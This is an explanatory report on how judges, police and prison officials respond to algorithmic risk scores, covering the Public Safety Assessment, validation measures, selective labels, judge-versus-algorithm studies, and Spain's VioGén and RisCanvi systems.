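# How Officials Respond to Algorithmic Advice in Criminal Justice: Methods of Study and Assurance

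## Algorithmic advice in criminal justice and the officials who receive it

Algorithmic advice in criminal justice is any score or recommendation that a formula produces from case data and that is given to an official before they make a decision about a person. The official may be a judge who sets bail or passes sentence, a parole board member, a police custody officer or a member of prison staff. Most of the advice concerns the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. The law leaves the decision with the official, so the advice affects the person only by changing what the official does.

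Algorithmic advice in criminal justice predates the computer. In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues trace it to the 1920s, when sociologists began building scales for parole boards. Ernest Burgess's 1928 scale for Illinois added up 21 yes-or-no factors.

Most tools in use today still resemble that scale. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on bail, sentencing and parole tools and found that most appear to use classical statistics rather than machine learning. Even COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker publishes little about how it works, seems to approximate a simple weighted sum. The only deployed machine-learning system they could identify was a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) at the Pennsylvania parole board. They give two likely reasons why machine learning is rare: the inputs are few and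 simple, so a complex model can add little, and complex models are harder to explain.

### From the arrest to the scores

Bail is the decision researchers know best. After an arrest in the United States, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person until trial and on what terms. Many courts give that officer the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that researchers built from past cases with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Dane County, Wisconsin, adopted it in 2017. While running a randomised trial there, Greiner, Halen and colleagues described the county's routine in detail in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020).

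Each morning the jail sent the county's assessors a list of new arrestees. The assessors looked up each person in the state court database, the FBI's national index and the public records of other places, typed what they found into a program and printed a report. They completed 15 to 30 reports on an average day.

The answers concern nine factors, eight about criminal history and the current charge and one about age. Race and gender are not included. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, defines each factor in detail in its *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022). Assessors may use only administrative records of adult cases, not anything the person says in an interview. A missed court date counts if the court responded with a warrant or similar order, unless the person was in jail that day. It still counts if the person was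 in hospital, although the assessor may tell the judge this.

The program turns the nine factors into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court (FTA) and one for a new criminal arrest (NCA), and a flag, present or absent, for a new violent criminal arrest (NVCA). APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points assigned to the factors. Cole, an invented defendant, is 22. Police arrest him for theft while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, did not go to jail for it, and missed one hearing eight months ago.

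| Factor | Cole's record | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
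| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to appear, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Failure to appear, older than two years | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | None | – | 0 | – |
| **Total (maximum)** | | **4 (7)** | **7 (13)** | **2 (7)** |
| **Result** | | **FTA score 4** | **NCA score 5** | **No flag** |

A dash means the factor is not used for that result. The last step uses fixed tables to convert points into results: 3 or 4 FTA points give a score of 4, 7 or 8 NCA points give a score of 5, and the violence flag appears at 4 NVCA points.

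Small changes in the record alter these results. If Cole were 23, his NCA score would be 4. The formula gives him a 4 and a 5 even if he missed the hearing because he was in hospital, whereas a clean attendance record would have given him a 3 and a 4. If the police had booked him for battery instead of theft, he would have received two more points, enough to raise the violence flag. The charge matters in practice because Dane County held some first hearings before the prosecutor had filed charges, and in those cases the assessors relied on the charge the police had proposed.

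### From the scores to a recommendation

Each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning scores like Cole's into advice for the judge. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the usual form, a grid with the FTA score along one side and the NCA score along the other, accompanied by a table. Each cell of the grid gives a level of release, and the table lists the conditions for each level, such as court reminders or monthly check-ins. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others agree on the contents. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the grid depends on local law, money and tolerance for risk. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* leaflet, for instance, matches scores of 1 and 2 with release on the person's own promise, and scores of 5 and 6 with supervision by pretrial staff. Cole's scores of 4 and 5 fall between these pairs, and two counties could easily choose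 different levels of release for them.

The grid cannot account for everything a policy team cares about. A person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence scores very low, so many jurisdictions add an instruction to raise the release level for certain charges. APPR's advice on such additions has varied. The guide permits them if they stay few, but the slides for *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) call for an end to charge-based "bump-ups".

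Dane County used an older kind of rule, the Decision Making Framework (DMF). It recommended one of four outcomes: a signature bond, cash bail of up to $500, cash bail of $501 to $2,500, or cash bail above $2,500. A signature bond requires no money in advance; the person owes the stated sum only if they break its terms, and the county rarely tried to collect. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now advises against recommending either detention or money bail, and APPR intends its matrix for use only after the judge has decided to release. The DMF addressed the larger question of whether to require cash at all. Anyone applying a finding from one court to another has to check which kind of rule the judges were given.

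A *score* is an estimate of how likely an event is. A *recommendation* is a proposed action, and it involves a policy choice that data cannot settle. The *decision* is what the official orders. Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. For example, journalists write that the PSA recommended release, and researchers refer to "PSA recommendations", when the recommendation came from the county's framework.

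### What the official sees and may do

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show all nine factor results and to report the three scores without merging them. A judge can therefore see that Cole's NCA score rests largely on his age and his pending charge. In Dane County, the commissioner (the judicial officer who conducts first hearings) received the report as a paper printout and had the charges and a police affidavit on screen. A prosecutor spoke about criminal history and the facts of the arrest. A public defender spoke about the person's home, family and job in the county, none of which enters the PSA. All of this took three to seven minutes, and an afternoon's session covered 20 to 40 people. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one, so the printout had little influence in those cases.

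At a hearing in the spring of 2018, a court commissioner followed the printout's recommendation when the lawyers disagreed. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a violent assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The printout recommended a signature bond with no conditions. The Associated Press (2019) quoted Commissioner Brian Asmus as saying, "Well, I think it's a close call," before he announced that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

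The recommendation did not bind the commissioner. Wisconsin law gave him its own list of considerations, including the gravity of the offence and the person's record. The law also allowed him to set cash bail only at the amount needed to secure the person's return to court. Because the framework also drew on the risk of new arrests, a commissioner could have a good legal reason to depart from its recommendation.

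Officials with access to the tool used it in different ways. When a commissioner referred someone to the pretrial office for supervision, the office applied the level that the framework recommended unless the commissioner named a different one, and commissioners rarely if ever did. At later bail reviews, few judges looked at the printouts. One who did told Greiner and colleagues that he used the two scores and the history behind them. He paid little attention to the recommendation, or to the violence flag, because he did not know how the program calculated the flag.

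### Other decisions, other officials

Bail decisions are among the quickest in the criminal justice system. A sentencing judge usually has a probation officer's written report and some weeks to read it, gives reasons in open court, and knows that a higher court may review the sentence. A parole board works from a prison file and often an interview. Its members are commonly political appointees with fixed terms, which makes them politically vulnerable when someone they released commits a serious crime.

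Police custody officers decide within hours and answer to superiors. Prison staff who assign security levels also answer to superiors, and a prisoner who objects must usually file an internal complaint first. In American immigration detention, an officer of the agency seeking deportation makes the first custody decision, and only some detainees can ask an immigration judge to review it.

These differences affect how widely any finding applies. A judge with secure tenure can reject a recommendation with little professional risk, though many American state judges have to win elections. An officer who needs a supervisor's signature for each departure has less freedom to reject a recommendation, even when the score is identical. DeMichele and colleagues also relay a warning that an instrument built for one stage of the process can produce large errors at another. Most of the research comes from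 the United States, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so it applies most directly to American judges.

### When is a decision an error?

Suppose Cole pays cash bail, comes to every hearing and stays out of trouble. The bail may have caused his good behavior, or he may have behaved just as well without it. Statisticians distinguish these possibilities using *potential outcomes*, which are what would happen in a case under each possible decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write *Y*(0) for what an arrestee would do on a signature bond and *Y*(1) for what the same person would do under cash bail. Each value is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it does not. The researchers judge each decision against *Y*(0).

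| | No harm if released on a signature bond: *Y*(0) = 0 | Harm if released on a signature bond: *Y*(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Official orders a signature bond** | Correct release | False negative |
| **Official orders cash bail** | False positive | Correct restriction |

A false positive is a decision to restrict someone who would have done no harm, and a false negative is a decision to release someone who then does harm. An official who released everybody would make only false negatives, and one who restricted everybody would make only false positives.

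False negatives are easier to see than false positives. The court finds out what a person does after a signature bond, but it can't learn what a person given cash bail would have done without it, so the bottom row of the table can't be observed in individual cases. In this *selective labels* problem, officials' choices determine which outcomes enter the data. The problem also affects which errors officials hear about, since a false negative may be reported in the newspapers, while a false positive looks the same as a sound precaution.

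Cases in the top row are also hard to classify, because the result depends on which event the researcher counts and how long the follow-up lasts. PBS Wisconsin followed the man whom Asmus released. Two months later he came to court with no new crimes on his record, and the release looked correct. A little more than two months after that, he broke his promise. The same order counts as a success or a false negative, depending on when the researcher stops following the case.

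Scores from 1 to 6 produce errors of this kind only once somebody chooses a cut-off. Cole, whose FTA score is 4, has to pay if a county demands cash from everyone with a score of 4 or more, but not if the cut-off is 5. Lowering the cut-off restricts more of the people who would fail and more of those who would not, and statistics cannot determine which trade-off is right. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* notes that even people with the highest scores are more likely to succeed than to fail. If that is also true of the people courts detain, a rule that restricted everyone with a 6 would produce more false positives than correct restrictions.

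### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that debates about these tools tend to run together:

- Does the tool predict well?
- Does it predict better than officials do unaided?
- What happens to decisions when officials receive its advice?

Whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether it improves the judge's decisions are separate questions. A tool may predict fairly well but no better than an experienced judge. Even a tool that predicts better than the judge may not improve decisions in court, because the judge may disregard it or follow it in the wrong cases.

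Part of the reason is that officials and formulas work from different information. The formula uses only the recorded facts, while the judge is also influenced by other things, some of them useful, like Cole's hospital stay, and some of them noise, like his manner in the dock or the judge's own fatigue at the end of a long list of cases. Whether these additions help or hurt on balance is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between courtrooms.

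To learn how the advice affects decisions, a researcher has to compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it in similar cases. But prediction is only part of a judge's job. At sentencing especially, the law may call for punishment or deterrence as well as an estimate of risk, so a judge who accepts a low score as accurate can still have a lawful reason to send the person to prison.

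## Accuracy of the model and quality of the decision

Researchers run a *validation study* to find out whether a tool predicts well. They work out the score that each person in a set of past cases received or would have received, then compare the scores of those the court released with their outcomes over a set period. The records can come from a court where no judge has ever seen the tool, so even a good result doesn't show how officials respond to its advice.

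Suppose a county released 200 people, and a simple tool with only two scores would have sorted them like this:

| | Missed court | Came to court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Low score | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that come true. If a high score counts as a prediction of a missed hearing, the tool is right about 30 high scorers and 90 low scorers, or 60% of the total. A clerk who predicted that everyone would come to court would be right 80% of the time but would not help the judge.

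Most researchers therefore report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who succeeded, with ties counting as half. The county's 40 failures and 160 successes form 6,400 pairs. The person who missed court has the higher score in 2,700 pairs and the lower score in 700, and the other 3,000 are ties. The AUC is (2,700 + 1,500) ÷ 6,400, or about 0.66. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

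AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure *calibration*, the match between the probabilities a tool states and how often the event happens. If the county's tool puts the risk at 30% for a high score and 10% for a low one, it is perfectly calibrated. If it put the risk at 60% and 20%, the AUC would still be 0.66, but a judge who believed those numbers would think everyone twice as likely to miss court as they were. A tool that gave everyone 20% would be right on average but could not tell one defendant from another. Judges need both accurate ranking and calibration, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

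Both measures also depend on what researchers count as failure. They often count new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crime and vary with how heavily the police patrol an area. Missed hearings are a more reliable outcome because the court records them itself.

### How well the tools predict

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. For sentencing tools, they report a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people, and 0.42 to 0.82 when smaller studies are included. An AUC of 0.42 is worse than chance, which is 0.5. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for general offending and 0.72 for violent offending.

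Desmarais and colleagues describe the pretrial results as typically good to excellent. Validity was generally similar across racial groups, although three comparisons showed notably lower figures for defendants of colour. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* reports that an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is commonly labelled "good" and one of 0.71 or above "excellent". The invented county's tool would be labelled "good" even though 70% of its high-scoring defendants came to court, so these adjectives need some care.

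The review covered research up to December 2018. In 2019, California passed a law requiring each pretrial agency that used a tool to validate it by July 2021 and publish the results, according to the Judicial Council of California. Local validation matters because a tool that ranks people well in one place may do worse in another.

Some critics argue that violent crime before trial is too rare for anyone to predict. In a later article on pretrial risk assessment, Desmarais et al. reply that the tools predict it much better than chance. Both sides have a point, since a tool can do much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) found that in Broward County, Florida, 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit violent crimes went on to do so, and 61% of those marked as likely to reoffend were arrested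 for some new crime within two years. Northpointe, which made the tool, disputed the analysis.

### What the case for the tools assumes

The usual argument for giving officials these tools is short: the tool predicts better than they do, so their decisions will improve once they have it. The conclusion follows only with some further premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The tool predicts the event better than officials do.
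2. The decision ought to depend on that event and on little else.
3. Officials who see the advice change some of their decisions.
4. The decisions they change are mostly ones they would have got wrong.
5. Therefore, giving officials the tool improves their decisions.

A validation study does not even show that the tool predicts better than officials, because it does not measure how well officials predict. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 predicts better than a judge who would score 0.60, but worse than one who would score 0.75.

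The cheapest way to measure how accurately people predict reoffending is to ask volunteers. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid showed 400 people recruited online 50 short case descriptions each. On average, the participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this result overstates human accuracy because the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. They report considerably lower accuracy in experiments without such feedback.

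Volunteers are poor substitutes for judges. They read a few relevant facts in a tidy format, while a judge reads police reports, hears lawyers' arguments and sees the defendant. To compare a tool with judges, researchers have to use court records, in which some outcomes are missing and the judges' goals are unstated.

### Missing outcomes

Court records show how people behaved after a judge released them, including those whom a tool would have jailed. Because of the selective labels problem, the records cannot show what would have happened if a tool had released someone whom the judge jailed.

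Jailed defendants might have behaved worse if released than released defendants with the same recorded facts, because judges can act on information missing from the data. Imagine 100 defendants with identical records. The judge notices something about 40 of them that the data do not contain, perhaps a threat made in the courtroom, and jails them. She releases the other 60, and 6 of them fail, a rate of 10%. A researcher who assumes that the jailed defendants would have failed at the same rate predicts 10 failures if a tool released all 100. But if the jailed 40 would have failed at a rate of 40%, the true number is 22. The researcher's assumption ignores the judge's skill in identifying riskier defendants and makes the tool look better than it is.

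Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated a sentencing tool in Virginia. The simulation suggested that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration and slightly increased reoffending. The increase in reoffending could be larger than the simulation suggested if Virginia's judges were picking out the riskier people among those with the same score.

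Judges act on information that the data lack. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined hearing records and other court forms for a sample of decisions in Harris County, Texas, that its data could not explain. It traced every one to an error in the data or forms, a charge from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the judge had mentioned. Decisions that looked arbitrary in the data therefore had reasons, but this does not show whether those reasons made the judges' predictions more accurate.

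*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a further complication with bail. The judge sets an amount, but release depends on whether the defendant pays it. Some of the people with missing outcomes therefore stayed in jail because they could not raise the money, even though the judge was willing to release them.

The problem of missing outcomes has no general solution. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the case in which judges act on unrecorded information, where researchers can narrow down the possible results but can't settle on one. To get a single figure, they must assume that the recorded facts fully explain which defendants have missing outcomes, and that every type of defendant had some chance of release. The Harris County cases make the first assumption hard to believe.

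### Goals other than risk

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have predicted badly, or she may have predicted well but had other goals. Economists call such goals *omitted payoffs* when a comparison between judge and tool leaves them out.

Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of missing a hearing and poses no danger to anyone, while another has a 10% chance of missing a hearing and a 15% chance of seriously hurting somebody. A tool built to predict missed hearings ranks the first defendant as the greater risk. A judge who is mainly concerned with violence, and is legally allowed to act on that concern, detains the second. Her decision counts as a mistake only when measured by the risk of missed hearings. Deferring to the tool would make her decisions worse by the standard she is supposed to apply, even though the tool's predictions are accurate.

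The law can also cause this mismatch, as Wisconsin's rule on cash bail did with Dane County's framework. The mismatch is even greater at sentencing.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes how researchers can account for some of these goals when they evaluate a policy. They assign a number to the harm of each missed hearing, new crime and detention, then judge the policy by its total harm. This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide how many missed hearings are as bad as one detention.

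### The New York simulation

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It studies bail decisions in New York City, a setting chosen partly to keep omitted payoffs small. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which left less room for other goals. The researchers also examined violent crime and racial inequality, because judges might still have cared especially about those outcomes.

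To deal with the missing outcomes, the study relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, which meant that each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is known, and counts as jailed the 20 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. That leaves 70 people free, the same number as under the strict judge. If fewer of these 70 fail than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose the extra defendants to jail better than the strict judge did.

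This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges' unrecorded information mattered.

The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the risk range, rather than mainly from the top. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as high-risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, which suggests that part of their trouble was inconsistency.

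In the simulation, the algorithm could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, though violent crime fell too.

These gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case and no judge departs from its score. The simulation also used a machine-learning model that the researchers trained for the purpose, whereas most courts use simple points scales. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations, applied on their own, would have misclassified more people than the judges did. A county that shows judges the results of a points scale has no good reason to expect a 24.7% fall in any outcome, and effects in real courts have so far been modest at most.

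### How many judges make systematic mistakes?

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of all the judges, which is a reasonable way to estimate what a city might gain but hides differences between judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) analyzed New York's judges individually, allowing each to have different goals and private information. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

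His test looks for rankings that no sensible set of goals could explain. Suppose two groups of defendants are alike in every characteristic that might affect a judge's goals. She releases one group, and half of them miss court. She jails members of the other group, and comparisons with more lenient judges show that at most 35% of those she jailed would have missed court. Neither her strictness nor any information she has beyond the data would explain why she jails the safer people and releases the riskier ones, so she must be misjudging the risk.

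The test works only if the researcher can name some characteristics that affect the judge's view of the risk and nothing else. For instance, Rambachan assumed that a judge might treat defendants differently because of race, but that a history of missed hearings mattered to her only as evidence of future risk. Someone who thinks judges also punish people for past missed hearings could reject that assumption, which would weaken the conclusion. Rambachan's 2022 draft shows that if every characteristic might affect the judge's goals, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate prediction.

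The 20% figure is a lower bound on the share of judges who made prediction mistakes, not the share of decisions that were mistaken. The other judges may have predicted well, or their mistakes may have been too small to detect in the data. The detected mistakes involved defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. Judges responded too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants, which fits the flat release rates that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

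The draft also reports evidence against replacing judges entirely. Letting the algorithm decide only the extreme cases in which judges made systematic mistakes never did worse than leaving every decision to the judges, and it improved a worst-case measure of missed hearings and detention by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case gave mixed results and could worsen the same measure by as much as 25%, depending on how much weight detention received relative to missed hearings. An algorithm that corrects judges' mistakes can still do harm if it also takes over decisions they were handling well.

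These comparisons disagree partly because judges differ in how many people they are willing to release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) removes that difference by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of people.

### One tool, many possible results

Even if the tool predicts better than the judge and serves the same goal, the result still depends on when the judge chooses to follow it.

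Imagine 1,000 cases, each with two possible decisions, release or restrict. Without the tool, the judge errs in 300. The tool by itself would err in 250, including 100 that the judge also gets wrong.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 550 | 150 | 700 |
| **Judge wrong** | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| **Total** | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two options, the judge and the tool disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 350 cases. The tool is right in 200 of these cases and the judge in the other 150. After seeing the tool's advice, the judge switches to its answer in 100 of the 350 cases and changes nothing else. Each switch corrects an error if the tool is right and creates one if it is wrong.

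| How the judge picks the 100 switches | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always when the tool is right | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Three times in four when the tool is right | 75 | 25 | 250 |
| At random | about 57 | about 43 | about 286 |
| Half the time when the tool is right | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Always when the tool is wrong | 0 | 100 | 400 |

A judge who ignored the advice would still make 300 errors, and one who always followed it would make 250. A judge with a good sense of when the tool is right can make fewer errors than either. If she resolved all 350 disagreements correctly, she would make only 100 errors, in the cases where she and the tool are both wrong.

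If a judge switched to the tool's answer in a random share of their disagreements, her decisions would improve a little, since the tool is right in 200 of the 350. But judges don't switch at random. A judge might accept the tool's answer only when it is harsher than her own, or defer to it in cases she finds confusing, where the tool may also be more likely to err. If fewer than half of her switches correct an error, her decisions get worse even though the tool is accurate.

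In every row of the last table, the tool is right in 750 of the 1,000 cases. After the judge changes 100 decisions to match the tool's answer, she agrees with it in 750 cases, the original 650 plus those 100. A court that tracked only the tool's accuracy and the agreement rate would record 75% for both, whether the judge had made 200 errors or 400.

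## Agreement with advice and influence of advice

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. It is easy to calculate because the case file usually contains both. The *override rate* is the share of cases in which an official who has seen a recommendation departs from it. *Influence* is the change in decisions that showing the advice causes, compared with the same cases decided without it.

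You cannot work out one of these figures from another. Suppose a court's tool produces recommendations in 1,000 cases. The judge reads 600 of them and departs from 60, an override rate of 10%. She never opens the other 400, and her decisions happen to differ from the tool's in 160 of those cases. She therefore agrees with the tool in 540 + 240 = 780 cases, or 78%. Someone who knew only the agreement rate might guess that she had overridden the tool in 22% of cases. The two rates are certain to add up to 100% only if the official reads every recommendation.

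### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Influence is harder to measure than agreement because it depends partly on a decision the official never made. *D*(1) is what an official decides in a case after seeing the advice, and *D*(0) is what the same official would have decided in that case without it. The advice influenced the decision if the two differ, but the case file contains only *D*(1).

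Two hypothetical police custody offices, Ashford and Brampton, each handle 1,000 cases with the same tool. Officers read every recommendation and choose between release and detention.

| | Ashford | Brampton |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the tool | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that would have matched it unaided | 950 | 700 |
| Decisions changed by the advice | 0 | 250 |
| **Agreement rate** | **95%** | **95%** |
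| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Influence (share of decisions changed)** | **0%** | **25%** |

If both offices stopped using the tool, Ashford's decisions would stay the same, but a quarter of the people in Brampton's cells would get a different decision. An inspector with only the case files could not tell the offices apart.

High agreement can also come from the mix of cases. If a tool recommends release for 90% of people, and an official who never looks at it also releases 90%, the two will agree in 82% of cases if their choices are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Influence can also be strong when agreement is low. Officers who match the tool in 60% of cases, but would have matched it in only 20% without its advice, have changed at least 40% of their decisions.

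### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks each risk indicator on a form as present or not present. The program adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines the protection a woman receives. Police check on her discreetly from time to time at the lowest levels, and may give her an alarm button or guard her house at the highest.

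According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, repeats the figure, once as a share of cases and once as a share of officers, which is a different quantity. Eticas infers that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". Its web summary of the audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, describes the decision as "being left to an algorithm".

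That may be true, but the 95% figure does not show it, because Ashford's officers delegate nothing and have the same rate. Three features of VioGen make the figure even harder to interpret.

Officers can raise the program's level but not lower it. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an officer agrees with the level in 850, thinks it too low in 50 and thinks it too high in 100. She can change the level only in the 50 cases where she thinks it too low, so the file will show agreement in 95% of cases although she agreed in 85%.

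The officer also supplies the answers from which the program calculates the level. Some indicators require judgement, such as whether the man has shown signs of extreme jealousy. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an official book on VioGén, reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.734 for the police form, where 1 would mean perfect consistency between assessors. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can mark a doubtful indicator as "present" and then accept the resulting level. The file records no override, even though her own view shaped the outcome. Ethnographers have seen something similar in an American police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the work.

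The figure is also old. The police sample behind version 4.0 of the form dates from late 2015, so a study from 2014 must describe an earlier formula. Version 5.0 replaced version 4.0 in March 2019. Eticas reports that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but gives no newer rate.

The 2019 change is better evidence of influence than the 95% figure. The new version added a second calculation, for the risk of homicide, which can raise a woman's risk level automatically. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The danger to the women who went to the police is unlikely to have doubled when the form changed, so the recorded levels evidently depend on the formula. This does not mean that the program persuaded anyone, because officers could not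 lower a new "high" rating they thought excessive.

Prosecutors and judges then receive the risk level, but the 95% figure does not cover their responses. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported her husband's threats, and the police rated the risk as low. She asked a judge to bar him from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of the low rating, and seven months later the husband killed both girls. A single case cannot establish what the judge would have ordered after a higher rating. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, found that judges could take the level into account when considering restrictions on the accused, but did not appear to treat it as decisive.

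Martínez Garay's team, based mainly at the Universitat de València, thinks the ministry's claims of success are consistent with the available data, but adds that it is difficult to compare the results with what would happen without VioGén. An estimate of the system's influence needs that comparison, and outsiders can do little to supply it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

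### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi estimates five kinds of risk for prisoners in Catalonia, including violent reoffending. Prison treatment boards use the results when they classify prisoners, and judges can review the classifications. The Catalan government publishes anonymised data on the system and commissioned an external audit, which appeared in 2024. Martínez Garay calls RisCanvi the most transparent of the three Spanish tools her team examined.

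Open data of this kind can be used to calculate an override rate if it includes both the level the program calculated and the level staff finally assigned. Estimating influence also requires the level staff would have assigned without the program. A team that keeps nearly every RisCanvi level may be deferring to the program, or it may know the prisoners well enough to have reached the same levels itself. Martínez Cristóbal, writing about both VioGén and RisCanvi, argues that algorithmic efficiency weakens officials' capacity to decide. This is a claim about influence, so a count of unchanged levels is not enough on its own to support it.

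An average could also mislead if influence varies by rating. Martínez Garay's team found RisCanvi fairly good at identifying people at low risk of violent reoffending but much weaker at identifying those at high risk. The officials responsible seem to have concluded that a low rating should allow a milder regime, but that a high one should not automatically lead to a harsher one. If staff follow that policy, low ratings will change many decisions and high ratings will change few. But when a classification reaches the courts, prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight. A useful study would therefore measure influence separately for each rating, and for prison staff and judges.

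### Judges who follow the advice often, and judges who rarely do

When officials often depart from a tool's advice, researchers can compare how often each official follows it. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues calculated how often individual judges followed a tool's recommendations for release. Fifteen percent of the judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

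Judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often they followed the advice. What the researchers knew about the judges explained only half of this variation.

Judges who often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller the more often judges followed the advice. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom followed the advice did so more often, more people could go free with no effect on public safety.

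As in the New York simulation, these differences can be treated as causal only if cases reach judges more or less at random, for instance through a rota or a lottery within each court. If a court gives its most experienced judge the most serious cases, she will release fewer people whatever she thinks of the tool. The influence of a judge's area makes this condition important, because judges in different areas may face different defendants, police practices and jails. Researchers can check whether age, charges and criminal records are balanced across judges. Such balance is reassuring, but only random assignment gives researchers a reason to expect that unrecorded facts are balanced too.

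Even with perfect random assignment, the comparison measures the effect of getting one judge instead of another. Judges who release more people may also set different conditions or send more court reminders. To attribute the result to their release decisions, a researcher has to assume that these other practices don't affect it. To predict what would happen if a strict judge released more people, the researcher also has to assume that those additional people would resemble the ones her colleagues already release.

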